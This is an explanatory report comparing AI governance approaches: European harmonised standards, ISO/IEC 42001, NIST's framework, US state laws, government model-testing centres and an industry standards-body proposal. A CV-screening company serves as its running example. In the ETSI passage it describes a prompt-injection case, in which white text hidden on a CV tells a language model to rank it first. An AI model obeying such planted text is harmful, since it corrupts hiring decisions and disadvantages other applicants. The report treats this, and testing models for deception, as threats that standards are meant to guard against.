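| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | German consultation closed on 7 October 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Submitted to enquiry on 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | Draft text dated 2026 |
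| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging of AI systems in general | 12 | Final draft by May 2026, unpublished in July |

Two of the drafts cover logging because ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for any AI system, while CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) relies on it and adds what the AI Act requires. Under the CEN draft, the records must let an authority reconstruct how the system was working and check that it was still the version the provider put on the market. The CV company would probably log each ranking, the model version that produced it and any change a recruiter made.

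How much the company logs depends partly on its own risk analysis. If a possible harm is irreversible, the company must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. It therefore has to decide whether losing a job opportunity is irreversible. If it decides that it isn't, the logs may be gone by the time an applicant learns, a year later, that the software may have discriminated against her.

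The dataset draft comes closer to measurement. *Artificial Intelligence*, DIN's project entry for the draft, says the standard will include metrics for how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. Some of the legal wording has proved hard to turn into a standard. As adopted in 2024, the Act let providers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias only where this was "strictly necessary" and other data would not suffice. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport, convenor of the working group on data, asked how anyone could standardise such phrases and appealed for help. The question matters to the CV company, which can't measure whether its software disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows, or can estimate, which applicants belong to that minority.

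The bias draft is supposed to contain requirements as well as concepts and measures. According to DIN, its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer consider unwanted under their own specification of the system. This could again leave the company and its customers to decide which differences between applicants are a problem.

The Luxembourg list has no general draft on accuracy. A DIN project entry says prEN 18229-2 was to cover accuracy and robustness, and the enquiry draft of EN 18286 refers readers to it for accuracy testing, but that number now belongs to the transparency draft. The closest match on the list for CV screening is a revision of ISO/IEC 4213, which covers measuring performance in tasks such as classification and recommendation. The company could use such a measurement method to calculate how often its software overlooks a qualified applicant, but would have to set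 the acceptable rate itself.

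## The voluntary approach: international frameworks that laws reward

A company can use ISO/IEC 42001 or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in any country and for any kind of AI system, whether or not a law regulates that system. Supporters of the voluntary approach see this breadth as its main advantage. A developer that sells in thirty countries can run one set of procedures, show the same evidence to everyone who asks, and add only what a particular law requires.

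No authority enforces these frameworks, so companies need some other reason to adopt them. Supporters expect customers, insurers and courts to provide it. A hospital can't inspect how a software supplier trains its models, but it can ask for a certificate. An insurer can offer better terms to a company that an outsider has audited. A judge deciding whether a company was careless can compare its conduct with a framework that other companies follow.

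Supporters often cite electrical safety as a precedent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, recounts how American property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing fires. No law required manufacturers to submit their products for testing, but insurers and retailers came to expect the laboratory's mark. Electrical codes later required some products to be certified by approved bodies of this kind. If AI standards develop in the same way, legislators can wait to see which voluntary standards work before making any compulsory.

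### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. As Dhiman (2026), in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, explains, it has the same structure as ISO/IEC 27001 on information security and ISO 9001 on quality, so a company that already follows one of those can extend its existing system to AI. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10 and form a cycle known as Plan-Do-Check-Act. For the CV-screening company from the previous section, one turn of the cycle might look like this:

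| Stage | Clauses | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 4 to 7 | Decides which products the system covers, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, sets objectives and trains staff |
| Do | 8 | Carries out the measures it planned, and assesses the risks again when the software changes |
| Check | 9 | Measures whether the arrangements work, audits itself and reports to top management |
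| Act | 10 | Corrects failures and changes the procedures that allowed them |

Planning includes a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect people, an impact assessment. The risk assessment covers what could prevent the company from meeting its objectives for AI. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, offers guidance on it. The impact assessment covers effects on individuals, groups and society, and ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, explains how to carry one out and record it. Both standards are guidance, so a company can't be certified against them.

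The impact assessment brings ISO/IEC 42001 closer to the AI Act's idea of risk. The CV company has to consider the applicant who is denied an interview because of a career break, even if she will never sue. But the standard sets no limit on how large an effect is acceptable, so the company could describe the problem accurately and then accept it.

An annex lists 38 controls, or measures for dealing with risks. Dhiman counts nine objectives that they serve, covering AI policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. One of the data controls concerns keeping a record of where data came from. Other annexes give advice on applying the controls, discuss use in different sectors, and list typical sources of risk, such as model drift, in which a model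 becomes less accurate because the world no longer resembles its training data.

The company doesn't have to apply all 38 controls. It chooses its measures, checks them against the annex for anything it has forgotten, and writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it applies and explains why it included or left out each one. A firm that only uses AI tools made by others could reasonably leave out most of the development controls. The CV company trains its own version of a licensed model, so it would struggle to justify leaving them out. It could also add its own controls, such as a monthly comparison of shortlisting rates for people with and without career breaks.

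The statement of applicability is probably more informative to a customer than the certificate, because two companies with the same certificate may have chosen different controls. The customer usually has to ask for the statement.

### What the auditors check

Certification starts with an audit in two stages. In the first, the auditor reads the company's documents, including the statement of applicability, and judges whether the company is ready for a full audit. In the second, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether the company does what its documents describe. If the CV company's procedures call for a fairness test before every release, the auditor might choose three releases and ask for those test results. The company must deal with any serious failure before it receives the certificate.

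A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year to check that the system is still working. To renew it, the company needs a new full audit.

Suppose the auditor learns that the CV software shortlists 60% of qualified applicants without a career break and only 42% of those with one. The auditor would check that the company had noticed the gap, assessed it and decided what to do. If the company had done so and kept records, it could pass with the gap still there, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no numerical limit for such gaps. The certificate also covers only the activities that the company included in the scope of its management system, so a company with three products could certify its management of just one.

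ISO and the IEC published a standard for the auditors, ISO/IEC 42006, in 2025. It supplements the general rules for auditing management systems with requirements specific to AI, including what auditors must know about the technology. Certification bodies had already issued the first certificates under the general rules, so a customer looking at an early certificate might want to know who the auditors were and what experience of AI they had.

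### NIST's framework

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It first went through several public drafts and workshops, according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. Anyone can download it for free. Companies receive no certificate for following it and simply declare that they do.

The framework divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and the organisation's attitude to risk, and supports the other three. *Map* means working out what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it might affect. Here the CV company would record that nursing employers use its product and that their applicants often have career breaks. It would then *measure* the difference in shortlisting rates, and *manage* the risk by deciding how urgent it is, retraining the model and watching the results.

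NIST also names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, which Dhiman lists. A trustworthy system does its job reliably, doesn't endanger people, withstands attacks and failures, protects privacy and keeps harmful bias under control. People can understand how it reaches its results, and its makers are open about it and accountable for it. These aims can conflict. The CV company needs data on ethnicity to test whether its software is fair to ethnic minorities, but would rather not hold that data for privacy reasons. Under the framework, the company decides how to balance the two.

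Because the framework covers every kind of AI, NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. Dhiman counts twelve risks in the profile that generative AI creates or makes worse, and more than two hundred suggested actions, each under one of the four functions. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

NIST is also revising the framework itself, according to a notice in the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). According to the notice, the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. At the end of September 2026, NIST still listed the framework under its old name, although the topic page was by then titled "Super intelligence".

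These deletions would probably change little for companies that follow the framework, since discrimination law still applies to them. But the instruction weakens the claim that one framework can serve every country. A European or Brazilian company that adopts NIST's framework accepts a text the American government can rewrite for domestic political reasons.

### One fault under four frameworks

Several narrower documents build on these two. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduced STAR for AI in 2025. This certification scheme deals mainly with cybersecurity across the AI supply chain, especially in the cloud. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company introduced AIUC-1 the same year for businesses that use language models, especially as agents. The company revises it every quarter, and businesses must reach set test scores to be certified. ETSI's EN 304 223 is a published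 European standard that sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI, from design to the end of a system's life. It covers threats that ordinary software doesn't face, such as a job applicant hiding white text on a CV that tells a language model to rank the CV first.

The differences are easiest to see with a single fault. Suppose the CV company adds a feature that summarises each application, and one summary credits a nurse with a licence she doesn't have. Language models make false statements of this kind, often called hallucinations, with complete fluency, so a recruiter may not notice. Trout and colleagues compared how four frameworks deal with the problem. Applied to the CV company, their findings would mean the following:

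| Framework | What it contains on false statements | What the company must do to conform |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 with ISO/IEC 23894 | No mention. The nearest control is on verification and validation | Define and document its tests, which it designs itself |
| NIST's framework with the generative AI profile | Names the risk, as "confabulation", and recommends safeguards to measure and reduce it | Nothing specific, because these are recommendations |
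| STAR for AI | A general control on validating outputs | Check outputs by a method it chooses |
| AIUC-1 | A dedicated control with specific safeguards | Put safeguards in place and pass tests by an outside body |

The safeguards in AIUC-1 include citations and groundedness filters, which check whether the source material supports each statement the model makes. Here a filter would search the nurse's application for a licence, find none, and block the sentence. A citation would link the claim to a line in the CV, so the recruiter could check it in seconds.

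For this fault, AIUC-1 clearly gives a customer more assurance than ISO/IEC 42001 does. A company that hadn't identified invented qualifications as a risk could hold an ISO certificate without ever testing for them. A competent company would identify them, but a customer can't tell from the certificate whether a particular company did.

A different fault would produce a different result. The career-break problem lies in the ranking, which makes no factual claim that a filter could check against the CV. ISO/IEC 42001's general requirements to assess impacts and plan tests apply to rankings as much as to summaries, and to older machine-learning systems that AIUC-1 doesn't cover. Trout and colleagues accept that the ISO standards give up detail for flexibility and a longer useful life, while AIUC-1 is rigid, burdensome and "something of a moving target". Three of the report's authors, including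 the lead author, disclose that they work for the company that owns AIUC-1. Readers can check the report's description of each text against the original, but a fault specific to language models was likely to favour a standard written for them.

### What customers, insurers and courts give in return

The reward from customers seems the most developed of the three. Dhiman reports that American agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat NIST's voluntary framework as an expected baseline. A supplier that can't describe its risk management in the framework's terms may lose the contract.

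The insurers' reward is still mostly a plan. Trout and colleagues argue that a good standard would show insurers which safeguards to check and help them decide faster whether to cover a company. The standard would also matter when a company makes a claim. In cyber insurance, an insurer may dispute a claim if the company misrepresented its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or let it lapse, so a certificate can become a liability for a company that doesn't maintain the practices behind it.

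Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers reward the adoption of sound standards, which implies that many don't yet do so. Instead, insurers have been removing AI from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, an American industry body, introduced standard wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and several large insurers have filed their own exclusions. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to care which standard its customer follows. Specialist AI policies offer up to $50 million of cover, which the report puts at a tenth or a hundredth of what the largest users will need.

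Courts are harder to predict, but Trout and colleagues expect American judges to look to NIST's AI framework rather than ISO/IEC 42001, because American courts already favor NIST in cybersecurity. They usually turn to its cybersecurity framework to decide what reasonable security is, and rarely refer to ISO/IEC 27001. This is probably because courts and plaintiffs prefer free documents, especially ones from an American government body. A company that wants protection in American courts might therefore benefit more from following NIST's AI framework than from paying for ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

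Neither is likely to settle a case. American courts often decide whether a company was negligent by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Under one version of this test, the Hand formula, a company is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose an invented nursing licence creates a 0.5% chance each year that a hospital hires an unqualified nurse who causes an injury costing $3 million. The expected loss is $15,000 a year. If a groundedness filter would prevent that loss for $5,000, the formula makes the company negligent for not installing one, even if it holds a certificate.

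Audit records could still help the company by showing which precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. But if its risk register listed invented qualifications two years before the injury, that entry would help the plaintiff's lawyer show that the company knew of the risk.

### Texas and Colorado

Legislators can make the reward more certain by writing it into law, as Texas did in an act that took effect on 1 January 2026. Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), the resulting chapter of the state's business code, bans several uses of AI, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the violation, though licensing agencies can impose extra sanctions. Fines range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a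 violation the company could have fixed and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't.

A company isn't liable if it discovers its own violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from a developer, a user of the system or anyone else who believes there is a violation
- testing, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
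- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another nationally or internationally recognised risk management framework for AI.

Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* calls this defence "self-discovery". The framework matters only for the last item, internal review. If an engineer at the CV company secretly programmed the software to reject applicants over 50, the company would have its defence without following any framework if an adversarial test exposed this, but would need to follow one if an internal review did.

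The reward is smaller still because the Texas act's discrimination ban covers only intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, isn't enough on its own to show intent. The CV software's 18-point gap for people with career breaks would therefore not break this ban, and the company wouldn't need a defence. Careful companies will seldom need the safe harbour, and it is unlikely to prompt those that discriminate on purpose to report their findings to the attorney general.

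The chapter doesn't define substantial compliance with a profile that consists of suggestions. A company that carried out 150 of the roughly 200 actions would have a good argument, but one that picked the easiest 40 might not. ISO/IEC 42001 would probably count as another recognised framework, and although Texas doesn't require a certificate, one would be convenient evidence. Because the act refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change what Texas companies must do to qualify without a vote in Texas.

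The frameworks may be more useful earlier in a case, when the attorney general investigates a complaint and can demand the company's performance metrics, the known limitations of its system and a description of its monitoring. A company that follows NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 should have most of this on file.

Colorado's AI act of 2024 offered a more valuable reward. It required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, a company had a defence if it discovered and cured its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and also complied with the latest version of NIST's framework and with ISO/IEC 42001, or with a comparable framework. Unlike in Texas, the framework condition applied however the company had found the problem. Colorado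 General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) separately presumed that a developer had used reasonable care if it complied with the act's own duties for developers and any further rules from the attorney general.

Companies had little chance to use any of this. Legislators postponed the act's start from February 2026 to 30 June. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the law was then challenged in federal court, and that the attorney general confirmed he would not enforce it over the summer while its replacement was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

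The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001. It regulates automated tools that materially influence important decisions, such as hiring. The CV company would have to give employers documentation on the software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. An employer would have to tell applicants that it uses the software, and explain the software's role to anyone it rejects within 30 days of the rejection. The applicant could then ask for a human review of the decision, where commercially reasonable. Companies get 60 days to fix most violations, whichever framework they follow.

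Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes the loss of the affirmative defences as less significant than it appears. Companies have less to defend against, since the new law drops the duty of care, the annual impact assessments and the compulsory risk management programme. But this is a problem for the voluntary approach, because a safe harbour attracts companies only if the law behind it creates a serious risk of liability. Colorado removed both the safe harbour and that risk, and the Texas defence protects companies from bans that they are unlikely to break by accident.

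### Why the certificate doesn't count in the EU

European law offers a stronger reward, the presumption of conformity, but following ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide it. The formal reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the Official Journal. Even EN 304 223, a European standard from ETSI, isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for standards under the Act to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI.

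The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 also differ in substance, and a citation wouldn't change that. Dhiman points out that the Act's duties apply to placing a system on the market and using it, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns how an organisation runs its processes.

ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company leave out a control if it justifies the decision in its statement of applicability, based on its own assessment of risk. The AI Act doesn't let the provider of a high-risk system leave out human oversight or logging, even if the provider considers them unnecessary. If the Commission cited ISO/IEC 42001 without restriction, authorities might have to presume that a provider met a duty it had openly decided not to perform. JTC 21 had to rule out such omissions when it wrote EN 18286.

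## The measurement approach: government institutes test models and issue guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 and the European drafts both leave companies to design their own tests. Supporters of the measurement approach argue that nobody knows enough yet to write those tests into a standard. Researchers have been testing frontier models for dangerous abilities for only a few years, and small differences in method can change the result. If a model succeeds at a hacking task on 5% of its attempts, a laboratory that gives it one attempt will probably report that it can't do the task, while one that allows ten attempts has a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing it succeed at least once. Under a standard that required models to fail this task, the same model could pass in one laboratory and not in the other.

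Supporters therefore want a public institute to test models and publish voluntary guidance on the methods that work. Formal standards can follow once there is evidence about which methods are reliable. A government institute is well placed to run these tests because it doesn't sell models and can test competing companies' models in the same way. It can also use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that most private auditors lack. Chris Fall, the director of NIST's AI center, has called independent measurement science "essential to understanding frontier AI".

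The obvious cost is that guidance binds nobody, and companies keep releasing models while the evidence accumulates.

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk reports that it continued after the change of president, but with a new name and mission. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

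The center's second renaming followed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the 29 September executive order that changed the government's word for AI. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to change its communications and digital systems to match. By 24 November, NIST was calling the center CAISSI in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on a draft about measuring uplift.

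The first renaming probably mattered more, because the mission changed with it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has made the center the industry's main government contact for testing, joint research and best practices on commercial AI. NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, mentions national security and international competition but not discrimination or consumer protection. The CV-screening company from the earlier sections would find little in this programme about its 18-point gap.

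The center depends on voluntary agreements with companies. It can't order a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault.

### Testing before release

The center announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. It later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026, so the center now has agreements with most of the leading American developers.

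The agreements let the center evaluate models before the public can use them and again after release. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. A model that refuses to explain how to break into a hospital's network may still be able to do so, and someone who later finds a way around the safeguards could use that ability.

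Specialists from other agencies can join the evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Some testing can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that companies hadn't released. That count doesn't show how often developers changed a model because of the results. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reported that officials weren't blocking releases, though their reviews could influence how and when models came out.

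### The executive order of 2 June

By then, officials were worried about how well new models, especially Anthropic's Mythos, could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The White House prepared an executive order, but President Trump called off the signing on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way" of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that the rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model and that some in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

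The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up the following process within 60 days:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
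3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the two choose those partners together.

The partners might include power companies or banks that want to find security flaws in their systems before attackers do. The 30 days end when these partners get the model, and the public may have to wait longer.

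The order says that none of this authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that the text forbids such a system.

NIST has only a small part in this. The three agencies consult it through the Commerce Secretary, whereas the May draft had them consult NIST's director directly. The American National Standards Institute's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) still singles out the benchmark as relevant to people who work on standards. But the order gives the NSA, an intelligence agency, the most consequential measurement, the one that decides which models the government wants to see first. Unlike NIST, which normally publishes its methods so that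 others can use and criticise them, the NSA has good reasons not to publish its own.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available. NIST's center has no such power, but developers deciding whether to cooperate with it will know that other parts of the government do.

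### A framework that only participants can read

On 4 August the White House went through a draft of the testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Forlini reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so only companies that might take part would know the details. The reason for this was unclear, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision baffling and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

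Some secrecy is sensible. Developers who know the tasks in a benchmark can train their models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores then mean little. A detailed list of attacks that models can almost carry out would also be useful to criminals. But the government could publish its method and threshold while keeping the tasks classified.

Outsiders need to know how a test was done to judge how reliable its result is. Suppose a rule covers any model that completes at least 60 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, and a new model completes 58. The standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 48% to 68%. The model might well have reached the threshold on another 100 tasks of the same kind. Someone told only that the model wasn't covered might think it was harmless, without knowing that the result was too close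 to call.

Secrecy is a bigger problem if the framework is supposed to lead to a standard. An ISO committee can't build on a method that its members aren't allowed to read. An insurer can't ask a customer for its score, a laboratory in another country can't repeat the test, and a start-up that wasn't at the meeting can't prepare for it. The order lets agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could help the recipients. But supporters of the measurement approach expect standards to improve as evidence accumulates, and classified evidence won't reach most of the people who write standards.

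### Guidance for AI agents

In February 2026 the center launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for example by sending emails, running programs or buying things. The initiative encourages companies to develop agent standards, supports open protocols that let different companies' agents work together, and covers research on agents' security and identity. Industry is supposed to do much of the drafting, and the center isn't writing a compulsory standard.

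Agent identity is already a practical problem. If the CV-screening company sold employers an agent that reads applications and books interviews, the simplest way to set it up would be to give it a recruiter's password. But the agent could then open everything the recruiter can, including salary records, and if it rejected 200 applicants overnight, the log would record the rejections under the recruiter's name. It would be safer to give the agent its own identity. The employer's system could then confirm that identity (authentication), limit the agent to applications and calendars (authorisation), and record which person it was working for.

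NIST's cybersecurity staff are working on this in a series of articles about agents' identity, authentication and authorisation. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared on 27 October and covers principles for designing such systems. A blog post is far less than a standard, but it lets engineers object to a bad idea before a committee has worked on it for two years.

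NIST also joined the NSA and CISA in October 2026 in issuing practices to help organisations prepare for AI incidents.

### The UK institute and the international network

Britain founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Like the American center, it tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to stop a release. In 2024 it published Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models. Shared software like this can standardise testing in practice without a formal vote, because laboratories that run the same code on the same model are at least giving it the same tests.

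The two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and published their findings. That November, they and their counterparts formed an international network, whose ten founding members included Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. The network has since also changed its name, and now describes its field as measurement, evaluation and science.

Its members have published a joint statement on assessing the risks of advanced AI, and reports on exercises in which several institutes tested the same models and compared their methods. These exercises are useful groundwork for a standard. They can reveal that two competent teams got different results because one translated the questions differently or graded the answers more strictly, and it's much better to discover this before a law depends on the test.

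However, none of these publications is a formal standard, and none appears to have been incorporated into one. An organisation can conform to ISO/IEC 42001 or EN 18286 without using anything the institutes have produced. A standards committee could adopt the network's methods later if someone proposed them.

### Bills to put the center into law

No statute establishes NIST's center, so a future administration could close it as easily as this one renamed it. Members of Congress from both parties want to establish it in law. The main bill is H.R. 9363, by the Republican Jay Obernolte. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the text that went before the committee in June, keeps testing voluntary and denies the center any regulatory or enforcement authority. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers,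 a requirement that the June order doesn't place on the NSA. It could publish its evaluations but wouldn't have to. It could also work with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries the United States treats as adversaries.

One clause bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity on the basis of what a company tells the center about it. Developers will probably be more candid with testers if their answers can't lead to a penalty. But if a developer gave the center evidence of a serious danger and then refused to fix it, the clause would seem to stop a regulator from acting on that evidence.

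Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a stronger role for the center in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released two days after the June order. The draft would establish the center in law and fund it with $100 million a year, according to FedScoop. Developers with revenues above $500 million would have to report accidents to the center and undergo audits by outside organisations that it licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

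| | Center today | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive decisions | A statute that expires after five years | A statute |
| Money per year | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | $20 million | $100 million |
| New duties for developers | None | None | Accident reports and outside audits |

The draft would move the center some way from measurement towards regulation. Less than three months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create a new federal body to make rules for AI, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and the Republican Chip Roy called that a "non-starter".

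Even supporters disagree about the funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million in H.R. 9363 insufficient and offered an amendment to raise the amount to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the center needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 on specialists the center could hire outside normal pay rules. Fifteen such specialists is very few for an office that is supposed to test every major developer's models for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

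The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none on 25 June. On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, developed as part of the wider draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements for frontier developers. The bill went to two committees the same day, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors was pressing for a committee session on it in September.

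Neither bill seems to have got further. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor. If a bill hasn't passed both chambers by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

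## The industry approach: developers set and audit common standards

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body. NIST's AI center can test models only by agreement, and Congress hasn't passed the bills that would strengthen the center, so the three companies intend to write common rules for frontier models without legal backing.

Supporters of this approach argue that the people who know how to test these models mostly work for the companies that build them, and that some companies already have elaborate internal rules. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, the law professor Gadinis (2026) gives the example of Microsoft, whose reviewers of sensitive uses have handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

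A private body can also change its rules quickly, which matters because a new model can make a test too easy within months. A federal agency usually has to propose a rule, consider public comments and prepare for a lawsuit, which can take years.

Common rules could also reduce the pressure to skimp on safety. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models. Another month of testing would save each $100 million in expected losses from accidents, but a developer that releases a month before its rival takes $300 million of business from it. Compared with neither testing, each is $100 million better off if both test. If only one tests, it is $200 million worse off (100 − 300) and its rival is $300 million better off. Each therefore does better by skipping the tests, whatever the other does.

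A rule that binds both developers would solve this problem if breaking it cost more than the $200 million a developer could gain by skipping the tests while its rival complies. The rule would also have to bind any other company that could take their customers.

### Hassabis's proposal

The idea gained support after 14 July 2026, when the head of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body for frontier AI. He wanted the industry to provide most of the money and the federal government to supervise. The body would work as follows:

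1. It sets benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier models. Others, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. Developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is involved.
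4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.

Developers would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own tests, keep them secret, and update them perhaps every quarter. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

Hassabis told Axios in an interview (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026) that most of the board's members should be independent and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. He called the June export controls on Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating the models' release without an established procedure. A developer in that position might well prefer a demanding test it can prepare for.

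Other technology leaders quickly praised the proposal. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its supporters and reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, thought it better than direct government regulation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. But the heads of the leading laboratories disagreed on who should have the final say. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release. Altman wanted a US-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

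### From a supervised body to a private one

The administration was interested at first. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was reviewing a plan for such a body, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would have supervised the body.

A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration. The fullest public account is 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on reporting by the American technology publication The Information. It attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

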